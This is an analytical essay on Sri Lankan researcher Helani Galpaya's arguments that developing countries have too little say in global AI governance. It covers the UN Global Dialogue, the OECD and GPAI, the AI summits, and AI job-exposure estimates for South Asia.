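# Helani Galpaya on the Global South in Global AI Governance

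## Who Galpaya is and where international AI rules are discussed

Helani Galpaya is the chief executive of LIRNEasia, a policy research institute in Colombo, Sri Lanka, that studies digital technology and infrastructure across South and Southeast Asia. Much of her public speaking is about who makes the international rules for digital technology. She argues that the Global South, a loose name for the developing countries of Asia, Africa, Latin America and the Pacific, has too little say in them. She thinks these countries need the means to take part and policies that fit their own conditions.

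Global AI governance usually means the principles, declarations, treaties and technical standards that governments and others use to try to steer AI across borders. No single body runs it. It happens partly in multilateral processes, where governments negotiate and decide, and partly in multistakeholder processes, where companies, civil society and technical experts also take part. The forums differ considerably in whom they admit. Sri Lanka is a useful test case because it is a small developing country that belongs to few of them.

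### Galpaya's work and appointments

Galpaya has degrees in computer science and in technology policy. According to her LIRNEasia biography, *Helani Galpaya*, she worked in banking and management consulting in the United States, and later at the ICT Agency of Sri Lanka, where she helped carry out e-Sri Lanka, a World Bank programme.

LIRNEasia calls itself "pro-poor, pro-market". Its *What we do* explains that the institute favours decentralised innovation, including through competitive markets, as a way to improve the lives of the poor, and that laws and regulations in many developing countries hold back access to digital technology. Galpaya similarly accepts markets but objects to concentrated market power. In *Digital Global Compact Deep Dive on Internet Governance*, her speaking notes for a UN briefing in April 2023, Galpaya (2023) credited private capital with providing a service that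 governments had failed to provide for years. In the same passage, she objected that a handful of firms dominate each layer of the internet, while smaller companies have no influence on the discussion.

The institute's research is largely empirical. LIRNEasia's *Helani Galpaya Archives* include a survey of more than 7,000 people across India on access to education, health care and work during the COVID-19 pandemic, and work on data sharing between companies and governments. On AI, its staff wrote most of a regional study of Asia for the Global Index on Responsible AI. According to LIRNEasia's *AI Governance Archives*, the institute and two partners launched the Asia AI4D Observatory, a three-year research and policy network, in February 2026 with support from Canada's International Development Research Centre and the British foreign ministry. Public money from the North therefore pays for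 some of this work on Asian policy. Galpaya has been open about such funding, and spoke at a conference in Singapore in February 2025 about what the Canadian centre's funding had achieved in Asia.

Galpaya has held two appointments in international bodies concerned with AI, and both seem to be over. One was in the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an intergovernmental initiative that fifteen founding members launched in 2020 to promote responsible AI. She sat on its working group on innovation and commercialisation, which looked at how to turn AI research into products, especially in small and medium-sized firms. An undated OECD speaker profile, *Helani Galpaya*, describes this role in the present tense, but LIRNEasia now lists it among her "recent past roles". The group's own page, *Working Group on Innovation and Commercialisation*, does not list her as a participant either. None of these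 pages gives the dates she joined or left.

A seat of this kind gives less influence than it may seem to. The group's members were experts who wrote reports, which did not need member governments' approval or represent their positions. But the group was open to people whose governments were outside the partnership, and its participants include people from Kenya and Egypt, neither of which is a member.

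Her other appointment was to a working group on AI capacity building under the Broadband Commission for Sustainable Development, which two UN agencies run. Capacity building means developing the skills, institutions, data and money that a country needs to use AI, regulate it and negotiate about it. The Commission lists the group under the date 16 November 2021. The Commission's *What competencies do public sector officials need to enhance national digital transformations?* lists Galpaya among the group's several dozen members, under chairs from UNESCO and Nokia. In September 2022 the group published a framework of the skills that civil servants need for AI and digital projects, which appears to have completed its work. Galpaya's current biography doesn't mention the group.

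She is also a former member of the advisory group of the UN's Internet Governance Forum. She was appointed in 2018, according to the forum's *Galpaya, Helani*. Her current posts include the board of the Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data and the steering committee of the International Observatory on Information and Democracy, which assesses research. None of the current posts listed in her biography is with a body that sets AI rules.

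### Who may join, who decides and what is binding

| Forum | Countries | Who decides | Legal force of its AI texts | Sri Lanka |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN General Assembly | 193 | Member states, with one vote each | None | Member |
| G20 | 19, plus the European Union and the African Union | Members, by consensus | None | No seat; may attend if the host invites it |
| OECD | 38 | Member governments | None for its AI recommendation | No seat; may adhere to the recommendation |
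| GPAI | 46, plus the European Union | Members, who admit others by consensus | None | No seat; may apply |
| AI summits | 87 endorsed the 2026 declaration | Each government chooses whether to endorse | None | Attended and endorsed in 2026 |

The UN is the only forum on this list where Sri Lanka has a seat by right. In 2024 the General Assembly passed two resolutions on AI, and that September member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation. Hans Wijayasuriya, the Sri Lankan president's special envoy, took part in the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Sri Lanka marks high-level engagement at the World's largest AI Summits*.

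The G20 is a forum in which the leaders of large economies coordinate policy. It has no application procedure, and its presidency rotates. Turobov, Coyle and Harding (2025), in *Pragmatic pluralism*, point out that China, Argentina, Saudi Arabia, Indonesia, India, Brazil and South Africa have all held the presidency in the past decade. Large developing countries therefore do get to set its agenda, but small ones mostly do not. African states have been represented indirectly since the African Union became a member in 2023, but no regional body represents Sri Lanka there. Of the UN's 193 members, 19 sit in the G20 in their own right and about 77 more are represented through the African Union or the European Union, which leaves just under a hundred without either form of representation.

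The OECD (Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development) is a group of mostly rich countries, with Mexico, Colombia, Costa Rica and Türkiye among the exceptions. Its main text on AI, the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), sets out five principles for trustworthy AI and five recommendations for national policy. More than 50 experts met four times between September 2018 and February 2019 to do the preparatory work, an OECD committee drafted the text, and ministers adopted it in May 2019. The OECD has revised it twice since. Non-member countries may adhere to it, which is a political commitment without legal force. Sri Lanka can therefore accept the text, but it had no vote on its contents.

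When GPAI merged its work with the OECD's in July 2024, the OECD (2024) said the joint body aimed to admit developing and emerging economies. The partnership's page *About our work, partnerships and governance* lists the conditions for joining. An applicant must adhere to the OECD recommendation, show that it actively advances responsible AI grounded in human rights, and be able to nominate experts on the subject. It must also pay €20,000 a year and win the consent of every existing member. The fee is modest even for a poor government. Nominating experts is probably harder, since a shortage of them is part of what keeps such countries out. Applicants may join some meetings while members consider their case. Observers, including companies and civil society groups, may speak in the plenary but have no say in decisions. Senegal is the only African member and India the only South Asian one.

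The AI summits are the loosest of these arrangements, with no charter or standing membership, and each host sends the invitations. The series began in Britain in 2023 and continued in Seoul and France before New Delhi became its first host in the Global South in February 2026, according to *Leading Global AI Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (2026), a brief from the South Centre, an intergovernmental think tank of developing countries. Sri Lanka's president, Anura Kumara Disanayaka, went to New Delhi at Narendra Modi's invitation. He proposed regional cooperation on affordable access to AI, shared language datasets, common evaluation and security tools, and training, as described in *Sri Lanka Reaffirms Commitment to Responsible AI and Deepens Bilateral Engagements*, from Sri Lanka's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Sri Lanka then joined the AI Impact Summit's declaration (2026), which describes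 nearly every initiative it mentions as voluntary.

The history of the OECD text suggests that a seat matters even though almost none of this is binding. G20 leaders welcomed AI principles drawn from the text within weeks of its adoption, and it is now a condition of entry to GPAI. The OECD also found in a 2024 review that the recommendation is a significant reference for national AI policy. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, argue more broadly that frameworks such as the OECD principles and the EU's AI Act are gaining ground without most developing countries having helped to write them. The spread of the OECD text is well documented, but it is harder to establish how much worse off a country is for having had no part in the drafting. That probably depends on whether it would have chosen the same principles anyway.

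### Counting the countries outside

The most useful count of participating countries is in *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the final report of the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, an expert group formed in October 2023. The count covers seven initiatives from outside the UN: the OECD and G20 principles, the drafting of the Council of Europe's AI convention, a GPAI declaration, a statement by G7 ministers, and the declarations from the first two AI summits. The group counted a country as a party if it had endorsed the relevant text, and membership of the European Union or African Union alone was not enough.

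As of September 2024, 118 countries were party to none of the seven, while only Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States were party to all of them. The 118 included 48 of 54 African countries, 44 of 54 in Asia and the Pacific, and 25 of 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean, but only one of 23 in Eastern Europe and none of the 29 in the Western group. Sri Lanka is almost certainly one of the 44 in Asia and the Pacific, since it belongs to none of the membership bodies in the sample and signed neither summit declaration.

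The figure is limited by its sample of seven initiatives. These overlap, since the G20 principles derive from the OECD's and mostly the same rich countries belong to the OECD, the G7 and GPAI. The sample also leaves out UN texts, such as UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, and regional ones, such as the African Union's AI strategy. Turobov and colleagues think the regional work has been neglected. They analysed 327 documents from the G20 and three regional forums in Africa, Southeast Asia and the Asia-Pacific, and argue that these bodies are building workable rules of their own. Their argument is a fair objection to treating the 118 countries as having no AI governance at all, but it applies less to Sri Lanka, which belongs to none of the three regional forums.

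Participation has widened since the count. Early reports, including Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026), said that 88 countries and organisations had endorsed the declaration, including the United States and China. The list that India later published has 89 names, 87 of them countries. The South Asian endorsers are Bangladesh, Bhutan, India, the Maldives, Nepal and Sri Lanka. If the UN group's sample included this declaration, Sri Lanka would no longer be among the countries that are party to nothing in it. Even so, 106 UN members did not endorse the declaration, and only 12 of the endorsers are African.

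GPAI has grown more slowly, from 44 countries to 46. In February it welcomed Malta and Saudi Arabia, neither of which is poor (GPAI, 2026). It is also preparing a policy toolkit with non-member countries.

China has meanwhile sponsored a new body, the World AI Cooperation Organization. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* lists Brazil, Russia, Cuba and Serbia among the founders, who signed in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) adds Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam, which signed on 31 July. There is no clear evidence that Sri Lanka has joined. Its deputy minister for the digital economy, Eranga Weeraratne, was in Shanghai that month for an AI conference, and his ministry titled its account of his speech there *Countries like ours deserve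 a seat at the table*.

### The record of Galpaya's views

The minister's phrase sounds like Galpaya's, so attribution needs care. Her fullest statement on representation is her own speaking notes on internet governance from April 2023. She mentions generative AI once in them, asking whether it needs its own venues instead of being handled within internet governance. Applying the rest of the notes to AI is an inference, but a reasonable one, because many of the obstacles she describes have little to do with the particular technology.

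Most of her later remarks are recorded only in short summaries by her institute. LIRNEasia's *ai for good Archives*, for instance, note that she spoke in New Delhi in November 2025 on a panel about how to put AI safety into practice, but describe the panel's theme more than her contribution. There is little record of what she said at a conference in Oslo the month before because the UN Development Programme held it under the Chatham House rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. LIRNEasia (2025) reports that she introduced the track on governing AI and data and drew on the institute's research into data policies across Asia. The conference has published a report of its conclusions, but they may not be hers.

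Her colleagues also speak and write about AI, and on some topics more than she does. Merl Chandana, who leads the institute's team on data, algorithms and policy, gives many of its interviews about AI. LIRNEasia's *Sri Lanka at WAIC 2026* (2026) examines Sri Lanka's position at the Shanghai conference, but it is the institute's work and does not show what Galpaya thinks of China's proposals.

No text found so far shows her criticising the AI work of the G20 or the OECD by name. The closest is an unsigned post in the institute's archive about taxing multinational technology companies, which reports doubts about whose interests the OECD's and the UN's tax proposals serve. Few of her remarks survive in full, so the lack of criticism is only weak evidence that she approves of either forum. Without such a text, though, any verdict on the G20 or the OECD drawn from her general argument is someone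 else's inference.

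## Why developing countries have little say, and what would change it

In April 2023, Galpaya argued that governments in the Global South are largely absent from international discussions because they are badly placed to take part, even though they care about the outcome. She was speaking at a UN consultation on the Global Digital Compact, where she opened a session on internet governance with the internet pioneer Vint Cerf and Tripti Sinha, the chair of ICANN, which coordinates domain names (LIRNEasia, 2023). Galpaya spoke about the Global South because Cerf and Sinha could speak for the technical community and the private sector.

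### Why governments are absent

Developing countries have little say partly because of how their own governments are organised. The internet affects telecommunications, broadcasting and the wider digital economy, and many governments have not settled which ministry is responsible for governing it. Galpaya asked how they could take part in decisions about the internet while their administrations are still divided by sector. She did not spell out the consequences, but a government without a lead ministry presumably has nobody to agree a position or choose a delegate.

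Even where one ministry takes charge, it may lack the capacity to engage. Galpaya thinks this can and must be fixed, because others exploit it. Companies try to turn national policy in their favour, and powerful states look for "a particular vote" on digital questions. A country can therefore vote without having worked out what it wants. She added that digital issues sometimes become a minor part of a larger trade negotiation. She gave no example, but a government that badly wants access to a market might well accept clauses on data that nobody in its delegation has studied.

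She insisted that developing countries' absence does not show a lack of interest. She said most of them want knowledge economies and a share of the tax revenue that their users generate for richer countries, and are already making policies to profit from AI and data. Many governments, she added, also go to great lengths to control the internet at home, partly by copying speech laws from countries with stronger checks on power. Six months later, Shamika Sirimanne, a director at the UN's trade and development agency, described similar demand, saying that ministers kept asking her what to do about AI, according to the captions of the Internet Governance Forum's *A Global Compact for Digital Justice* (2023).

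This is good evidence that governments care about digital technology, but weaker evidence that they care about international talks on it. Santosh Sigdel of Digital Rights Nepal said at the same forum that governments in South Asia did not even know about the Compact, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *IRPC Human Rights Law and the Global Digital Compact* (2023). Galpaya pointed out that countries in a fiscal squeeze, some of them in IMF bailouts, were spending every incoming dollar on food, social payments, water and electricity. She said nobody in that position would negotiate for digital funding. Some of these governments may therefore be making a sensible choice when they stay away from the talks. If so, training officials will help only if the talks lead to decisions important enough to justify sending them.

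### "Multistakeholder theatre"

Galpaya also objected that people who do take part may have little effect on decisions. She used the phrase "multistakeholder theatre" for processes that appear participatory, while governments sometimes take the binding decisions afterwards, among themselves or at home. Even a large and diverse consultation can be theatre in this sense if nobody has to act on it. She said the same can happen nationally, when a ministry holds a public consultation but the defence or security establishment has more influence on the final text. She thought civil society had gained influence internationally, but mainly the groups with money and good contacts.

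Her criticisms of how the UN drafted the Compact come from the Internet Governance Forum in Kyoto in October 2023. The harshest may not reflect her full view. The programme, IT for Change's *A Global Compact for Digital Justice* (2023), lists her in a "Break it" round about the Compact's gaps, and she told the audience that she would argue only one side, as asked.

According to the Internet Governance Forum captions, Galpaya said the UN had flown people around the world to produce a draft that largely repeated what civil society had been saying for decades. She said the UN could have done more of this online, and governments could have spent the savings on connectivity and institutions. The UN had also consulted civil society, companies and governments separately. She thought this was useful at first, because each group had a lot to say, but the groups had yet to bargain with each other.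 It seemed to her that the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, and his team would settle the differences themselves. She called it "really poor form" not to tell everyone else the next steps, and asked for a long, structured negotiation with facilitators.

She also thought the draft avoided the question of money. It called for funding commitments without saying who would pay or how countries might share taxes on global technology companies. Small countries were left with an OECD proposal that one large country was delaying, UN proposals that required tiny states to bargain with big ones, or separate national taxes.

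She was milder at a second session that week. The official captions, in the Internet Governance Forum's *IRPC Human Rights Law and the Global Digital Compact* (2023), do not name her, but the Digital Watch transcript does. She replied to Sigdel that the UN had made a real effort and that the process was "much more consultative than many other global processes". She said no consultation is perfect because privileged and knowledgeable people always take part more. She added that Gill and several ambassadors had come to hear the criticism, so there was at least a "theater of listening", but she did not know what influence it had.

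Digital Watch's automatic summary of this session is unreliable. According to the summary, Galpaya praised the Compact for recognising that human rights and socioeconomic rights depend on each other, but in the transcript she complains that people treat the two separately.

### Her remedies and how far they apply to AI

In her April briefing, Galpaya asked for help for governments, smaller companies and civil society groups without inside access. She also wanted people to decide whether multistakeholder work is for discussion, setting the agenda or influencing rules, and then to work out how it connects to government decisions. She gave this connection the most weight. She wanted stronger checks on both states and companies, and said platforms, for example, should offer a fair process to people whose posts they remove. She asked about separate venues for generative AI because she worried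 that putting every new technology under internet governance makes the subject seem exclusive and narrows the discussion.

Most of this is general. She did not say how much money participants need, which body would hold a state to account, or what rule would require negotiators to use what they hear.

Her points about divided ministries and weak capacity carry over easily to AI, because AI cuts across at least as many ministries as the internet does. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the consultations before the UN's 2026 meeting on AI, governments were the only group to rank capacity building first, while most other groups put safety first. This fits her account of weak capacity, but it does not measure the shortage, because governments have an interest in asking for help.

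Her point about trade needs more evidence. Tanner and colleagues describe Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on supply chains for semiconductors, AI and rare earths, which Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, Kazakhstan and Panama joined in June 2026. The initiative clearly combines AI policy with trade, but it is much less clear whether any of these governments gave up a say over AI rules in exchange for something else.

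It is also uncertain how much influence a seat in AI talks brings. Open bodies such as ICANN coordinate parts of the internet, but a few companies build the leading AI models. *Advancing AI Governance through Practical, Contextualized Policy Ideas* (Hickok, Kakkar and Pielemeier, 2026) reports the UN scientific panel on AI's finding that decisions about training data, safety and access stay largely with these companies and outside public oversight. A well-prepared delegate from Colombo might change what governments agree among themselves, but Galpaya's argument gives less reason to think this would change what the companies do.

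A separate venue for AI adds to the work of the small, divided ministries she described, a drawback she did not discuss. In one week of July 2026, Geneva hosted the UN's new dialogue on AI, a summit run by the UN's telecommunications agency, and a forum on the information society. A large conference in Shanghai followed ten days after the dialogue closed. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) recommends holding the UN dialogue alongside the other Geneva meetings, partly to save resources.

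### Governments that want control

Galpaya raises the hardest objection to her own case, which is that some governments want a say so that they can control speech and data. She said that they invoke national unity and security to take control of data flows, and label speech they dislike as hate speech or disinformation. In Kyoto, she described an online safety bill proposed in Sri Lanka, her own country, as a way to curb speech. If governments like these gain influence, international rules could get worse, and their own citizens would probably suffer most.

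She replies that excluding them produces an increasingly fragmented, "us-vs-them internet". Including them gives others a chance to persuade them gradually and to meet their legitimate needs. One such need is access to content held in another country, and she wanted trusted global processes for this. A government that could rely on such a process would presumably have less reason to force companies to keep data within its borders.

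The reply is convincing that shutting a government out of talks takes away little of its power, since it can censor its own network without international approval. The argument for including such governments is weaker, and some of Galpaya's own examples count against it. In Kyoto she asked who would hold to account the country with the world's largest firewall, evidently China. China has a permanent seat on the UN Security Council and has kept the firewall. South Asian governments were also rushing through restrictive laws during the Compact consultation. She conceded that the multilateral system has no mechanism for holding states to account, though she blamed the system rather than the Compact, so her case for inclusion relies on checks that do not yet exist.

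Still, the objection is a poor reason to leave out developing countries in particular, since powerful undemocratic states already have seats. It also applies only to governments, while much of Galpaya's case is about smaller companies and civil society groups, which often disagree with their governments. Including them may be the best safeguard available, though an imperfect one, because the activists with the most to say about repression may be in jail or exile.

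The warning about fragmentation applies only partly to AI. The internet loses much of its value when countries cut themselves off from it, whereas countries can use different AI models without a similar loss. AI rules do fragment, however. Chatham House points out that developers, particularly in less developed countries, may have to pay for certification several times if each jurisdiction tests AI systems in its own way. This is a real burden, but it does less harm than a divided internet would.

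### The first UN Dialogue on AI

The UN General Assembly set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025 to follow up on the Compact. Its first session, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, is a useful test of Galpaya's argument because every member state could attend and the only subject was AI.

The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reports that 163 country delegations attended the meeting, nearly twice the number of countries that endorsed the New Delhi declaration in February, although some 30 UN members did not attend. Counts of participants vary from more than 3,000, including over 60 ministers, in CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* to 2,200 in the Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026). El Salvador's and Estonia's ambassadors to the UN chaired the meeting.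 They had consulted for about six months beforehand, and more than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa, according to Aneja and Gupta (2026) in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres opened the meeting by calling for wider access to AI and for the protection of children, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). Katie Strickland, a senior adviser from the White House science office, spoke for the United States about adoption and economic growth. Aneja and Gupta, of the Indian research group Digital Futures Lab, describe the United States as outside the Dialogue or peripheral to it. Because Strickland spoke there, "peripheral" is the fairer word. Raman Jit Singh Chima gave a civil society keynote in the plenary on 7 July (Chima 2026, *APC's keynote address at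 the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026*).

Delegates also heard the first report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a UN group of 40 experts from all five UN regions. Its co-chairs are the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. According to Tanner and colleagues, the panel found that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. The panel attributed the divide between countries to differences in their capacity to influence how AI develops, as well as in their access to it, which is close to Galpaya's view. The co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought that would politicise the evidence.

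The meeting decided very little. Its formal result is a summary by the co-chairs that lists four areas of "emerging convergence", according to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. These are that AI holds promise if countries build capacity and do not settle for access alone; that gaps in computing power, data and skills call for sustained investment; that human rights, especially those of children, need protection; and that no single government or company can govern AI alone. None of the four points specifies who will pay, which was also Galpaya's complaint about the draft Compact. Costa Rica made one of the more concrete proposals, for minimum compatibility between national rules by 2027. According to Chatham House, this could include shared terms, comparable risk categories and compatible ways of reporting incidents.

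Opinions of the Geneva meeting were mixed. Tanner and colleagues summarise a discussion later that month in which more than one participant called the meeting the first real opportunity for governments in the Global South to shape AI governance, though others found it abstract.

Civil society groups from developing countries were more critical. *Southern civil society groups call for fair AI governance* (Lean, 2026) reports that before the meeting, two coalitions said the emerging AI order lacks legitimacy and called for one led by the South. Afterwards five coalitions, some of them Southern, published the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026). They welcomed the Dialogue as a start, but said that women and Indigenous Peoples had too small a part in it and that there were few chances to engage governments directly. They asked for plenary speaking slots for civil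 society groups, at least two weeks' notice of changes to panels, and help with visas. According to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*, they also wanted a way for people who could not take the floor to contribute. These problems are fairly cheap to fix, and are the sort that Galpaya's call to support outsiders would cover.

Aneja and Gupta raise the deeper objection that the UN lacks the authority to turn such discussions into enforceable commitments. They also argue that much of the agenda rested on the assumption that more access to AI is good for developing countries, and they found that the use of AI in war and domestic surveillance was largely missing. That omission lends some support to the objection about undemocratic governments, because a forum that admits every state may more easily avoid subjects that would embarrass many of them.

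It is too early to say whether the Dialogue is theatre in Galpaya's sense. Hickok and colleagues praise its inclusivity but see a "glaring lack of clarity" about its purpose. A second session will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, and the General Assembly has not yet authorised any after that. Hickok and colleagues expect the summaries to feed into talks between governments before the General Assembly reviews the Compact in 2027. Galpaya was worried about this sequence of a wide discussion followed by a negotiation among governments. The Global Network Initiative reports that participants at a follow-up meeting in Geneva asked for more openness about how contributions shape the agenda. Without that, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the consultation affected the review.

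### China's call for inclusion

China made its own case for inclusion at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference, held in Shanghai from 17 to 20 July. Xi Jinping called for a "just and equitable" system of global AI governance and said AI should not be one country's "solo performance". Sachini Ranasinghe, a senior researcher at LIRNEasia, compared his speech with the one Sri Lanka's deputy minister, Eranga Weeraratne, gave there.

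Ranasinghe found that the two largely agreed, since both wanted developing countries to have more capacity and a fairer system of rules. But Weeraratne put more weight on writing the rules together, which she thought was less explicit in Xi's speech. He also said that safety rules would mean little unless developing countries had the technical capacity to carry them out, and that each country should keep sovereignty over its data and digital infrastructure.

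Speeches are limited evidence, because a host gives up little by calling for inclusion. They do not show how much influence smaller members will have in China's World AI Cooperation Organization. As Galpaya's objection suggests, a government can use sovereignty over data to protect citizens from foreign companies or to control what those citizens say and read. China offers help with capacity, which poorer governments want. But Galpaya's warning about powerful states seeking votes applies to China as much as to the United States, and a country that depends on either for computing power and training may find it hard to vote against its supplier.

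## The risks she stresses and the capacity she would build

Galpaya's call for policies that fit local conditions matters more if AI affects developing countries differently from rich ones. The effect on jobs is the most studied, and she doubts that the usual estimates apply well to Asian workers.

### Jobs and AI exposure

At a policy dialogue in New Delhi on 15 January 2026, Galpaya discussed the World Bank's estimates of AI exposure in South Asia. AI exposure is an estimate of how many of a job's tasks AI could perform or change, not a forecast of job losses. She said the region as a whole appears less exposed than others (LIRNEasia, 2026). India and Nepal score low because many of their people farm or do low-skilled work, while Bhutan and Sri Lanka score higher because their workforces are more skilled. She added that AI may take over some of a job's tasks without eliminating the job.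 Her main objection was that the method assumes a job involves the same tasks in Asia as in America or other OECD countries.

The estimates come from the World Bank's *South Asia Development Update* (2025), which uses an index that scores each occupation by how much its required skills overlap with what generative AI can do. It applies these scores to labour force surveys from five South Asian countries and 25 other developing economies, and counts a job as exposed if its occupation ranks in the top half. A second index estimates how essential people will remain to the work, for instance because it involves face-to-face contact or responsibility for decisions. AI is more likely to help workers in jobs that score high on both indexes, such as doctors and teachers, and more likely to replace those in exposed jobs that score low on the second, such as call centre agents and secretaries.

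On this method, about 22% of South Asian jobs are exposed to AI. AI would probably help the workers in about 15% of all jobs and could replace those in another 7%. In other developing economies, 15% of jobs are at risk of replacement. South Asia's exposed jobs are relatively well paid and account for 42% of wage earnings. Sri Lanka, Galpaya's own country, looks the most vulnerable of the five countries because it has the largest share of exposed jobs and the smallest proportion of exposed jobs in which AI would complement the worker.

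An example with invented numbers illustrates her objection. Suppose a bookkeeper in Ohio works 40 hours a week and spends 30 of them entering and checking figures on a computer, work that AI could do, so the job is 75% exposed. A bookkeeper in Kandy works the same hours but spends 28 of them collecting paper receipts, visiting customers and chasing payments. Only the other 12 hours go to work that AI could do, so the job is 30% exposed, but a method that applies the American task list to both jobs would score it at 75%. The World Bank's index measures skills instead of hours, but it has the same weakness. The Bank acknowledges that the task data come from advanced economies and may not fit developing ones exactly.

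Some newer studies try to correct for this. *Workers' Exposure to AI Across Development Stages* (Lewandowski, Madoń and Park, 2025) uses surveys of workers in 53 countries about the tasks they do, such as how often they use email, fill in forms or solve complex problems. Average exposure in the least developed countries is about 0.5 US standard deviations below the American level when measured with American task content, and 0.8 below when measured with local task content. Galpaya is therefore right about the method, but correcting it strengthens the conclusion that workers in poorer countries are less exposed.

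The correction is weak for South Asia. The Sri Lankan data come from urban workers surveyed between 2012 and 2014, and the study leaves out farmers in every country. Lewandowski and colleagues had no surveys for India, Pakistan or Bangladesh, so they predicted exposure there from national statistics, and their country list does not include Nepal or Bhutan. Their study therefore cannot confirm the ranking Galpaya described within the region.

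In *Global Automation Atlas*, Garg, Crosta and Baier (2026) keep the American list of tasks but use a language model to judge whether automating each one would be feasible in each of 124 economies. In low-income economies, 43.2% of task-country pairs count as exposed by the American standard but not by the local one, compared with 6.7% in high-income economies. Their measure covers all automation, including machinery and simple software. It predicts firms' use of AI better than fixed scores do in 19 of 23 countries, but that test used European data. It doesn't really answer Galpaya's objection, because it adjusts for local conditions but not for differences in what workers do.

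Other researchers still use the old assumption. *The Delegation Divide* (2026), an index of which work people could hand to AI agents, applies American task data to every country and acknowledges the problem. When it substitutes a European list of skills, the slope in its comparison of countries falls from 7.23 to 4.66, so the choice of list can change the estimated gap considerably. According to *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026), another method starts from Polish tasks, which are hardly closer to Sri Lankan ones.

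Galpaya's colleague Gayani Hurulle, a senior research manager at LIRNEasia, pointed out that most poorer countries also classify jobs in less detail, according to Ekanayake's (2026) report of her talk in *Measuring AI exposure in the labour market*. The American database has a separate entry for orthopaedic surgeons, for example, while the international classification groups them with other specialist doctors. At the same session, Ali Abboud of the American University of Beirut presented an alternative for the Middle East and North Africa. His team asks regional experts which human skills AI could replace, and uses local job advertisements to identify the skills each job requires. He acknowledged that advertisements over-represent some countries and sectors.

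Low exposure is not necessarily good news. *Disruption without Dividend?* (Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler, 2026), a joint paper of the International Labour Organization and the World Bank, covers 135 countries. According to Dawn, it found that in developing countries, workers in jobs AI could automate are often already online, while many of those AI could help lack reliable internet access. The losses may therefore arrive before the gains.

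There are already signs of this in South Asia. The World Bank analysed 28 million online job listings and found that after ChatGPT's release, monthly listings fell by about 20% in the white-collar occupations most open to replacement by AI. The slowdown was largest for entry-level and moderately skilled workers. Listings held up in exposed jobs where people remain essential. This is better evidence than an exposure score because it records what employers did. However, most of the listings are for office jobs in Indian cities, and a wider slump in technology hiring at the time may explain part of the fall.

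### Who gains from AI

In New Delhi, Galpaya also argued that most of the economic value from AI will probably go to the multinationals that control the core technology, data and platforms. Workers in India, Pakistan, Bangladesh and Sri Lanka have helped build AI systems by labelling the text and images that models learn from. She said automation is already making many of these low-paid jobs obsolete, and that even software engineers may gradually be replaced.

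She sounded more hopeful in Pune four days later. LIRNEasia (2026) reports her saying that as AI takes over coding and large-scale labelling, people increasingly set its objectives and check its output. New jobs are appearing that need judgement and expertise, so widespread losses are not yet fully visible in these parts of the industry. The two talks are compatible, but a company is unlikely to hire somebody who labelled images for a few dollars a day to supervise its models.

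AI investment is concentrated. Cai and Guan (2026), in *The Differentiated Global South*, a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, cite private AI investment in 2025 of $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. But investment is not the same as profit, and some of the benefit reaches South Asia. The World Bank's *South Asia Economic Update, October 2026* found that South Asian suppliers' links with American customers have grown faster in sectors more exposed to AI. People who use a cheap AI service also benefit in ways that company accounts don't record. Galpaya's prediction about who will collect most of the revenue is plausible, but it does not follow that everyone else will be worse off.

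Her remedies are mainly competition and tax policy. At the digital rights conference RightsCon in February 2025, she called for rules that put local job platforms on an equal footing with international ones, according to LIRNEasia (2025). She wanted workers to be able to take their data with them when they change platforms, perhaps through digital lockers that share a person's credentials with their consent. She also wanted regulators to look beyond short-term benefits to consumers and consider how a well-funded global company might come to dominate a local market.

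These remedies suit job platforms better than AI developers. A Sri Lankan regulator can set conditions for a platform that hires Sri Lankans, but it has little power over a company that trains a model in California and sells access online. Galpaya had said in April 2023 that governments were unable to use traditional competition tools against dominant internet firms. In New Delhi she called for more international coordination. That would help, but it depends on the same talks in which small countries have little influence.

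### Language tools, misinformation and copied laws

At a media conference in Bonn in June 2024, Galpaya said that platforms and fact-checking organisations need to work together on misinformation. Platforms understand what makes content spread, she said, while fact-checkers try to establish whether it is true. She suggested taxing platform companies to pay for fact-checking and digital literacy (LIRNEasia, 2024). In May 2025 she pointed out that platforms and search engines have also taken revenue from traditional news organisations (LIRNEasia, 2025), which presumably leaves fewer journalists to correct false stories.

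Weak language tools make the problem harder. In Bonn she asked researchers to build basic tools for less widely spoken languages, including translation, summarisation and sentiment analysis, which detects whether a text is positive or negative. Without such tools, a platform will struggle to detect a false rumour in a small language before it spreads. General-purpose models have become much stronger since she spoke, and may now do some of this work without separate tools. Somebody still has to test how well they do it in each language, and few companies have much commercial reason to test them in the smaller languages.

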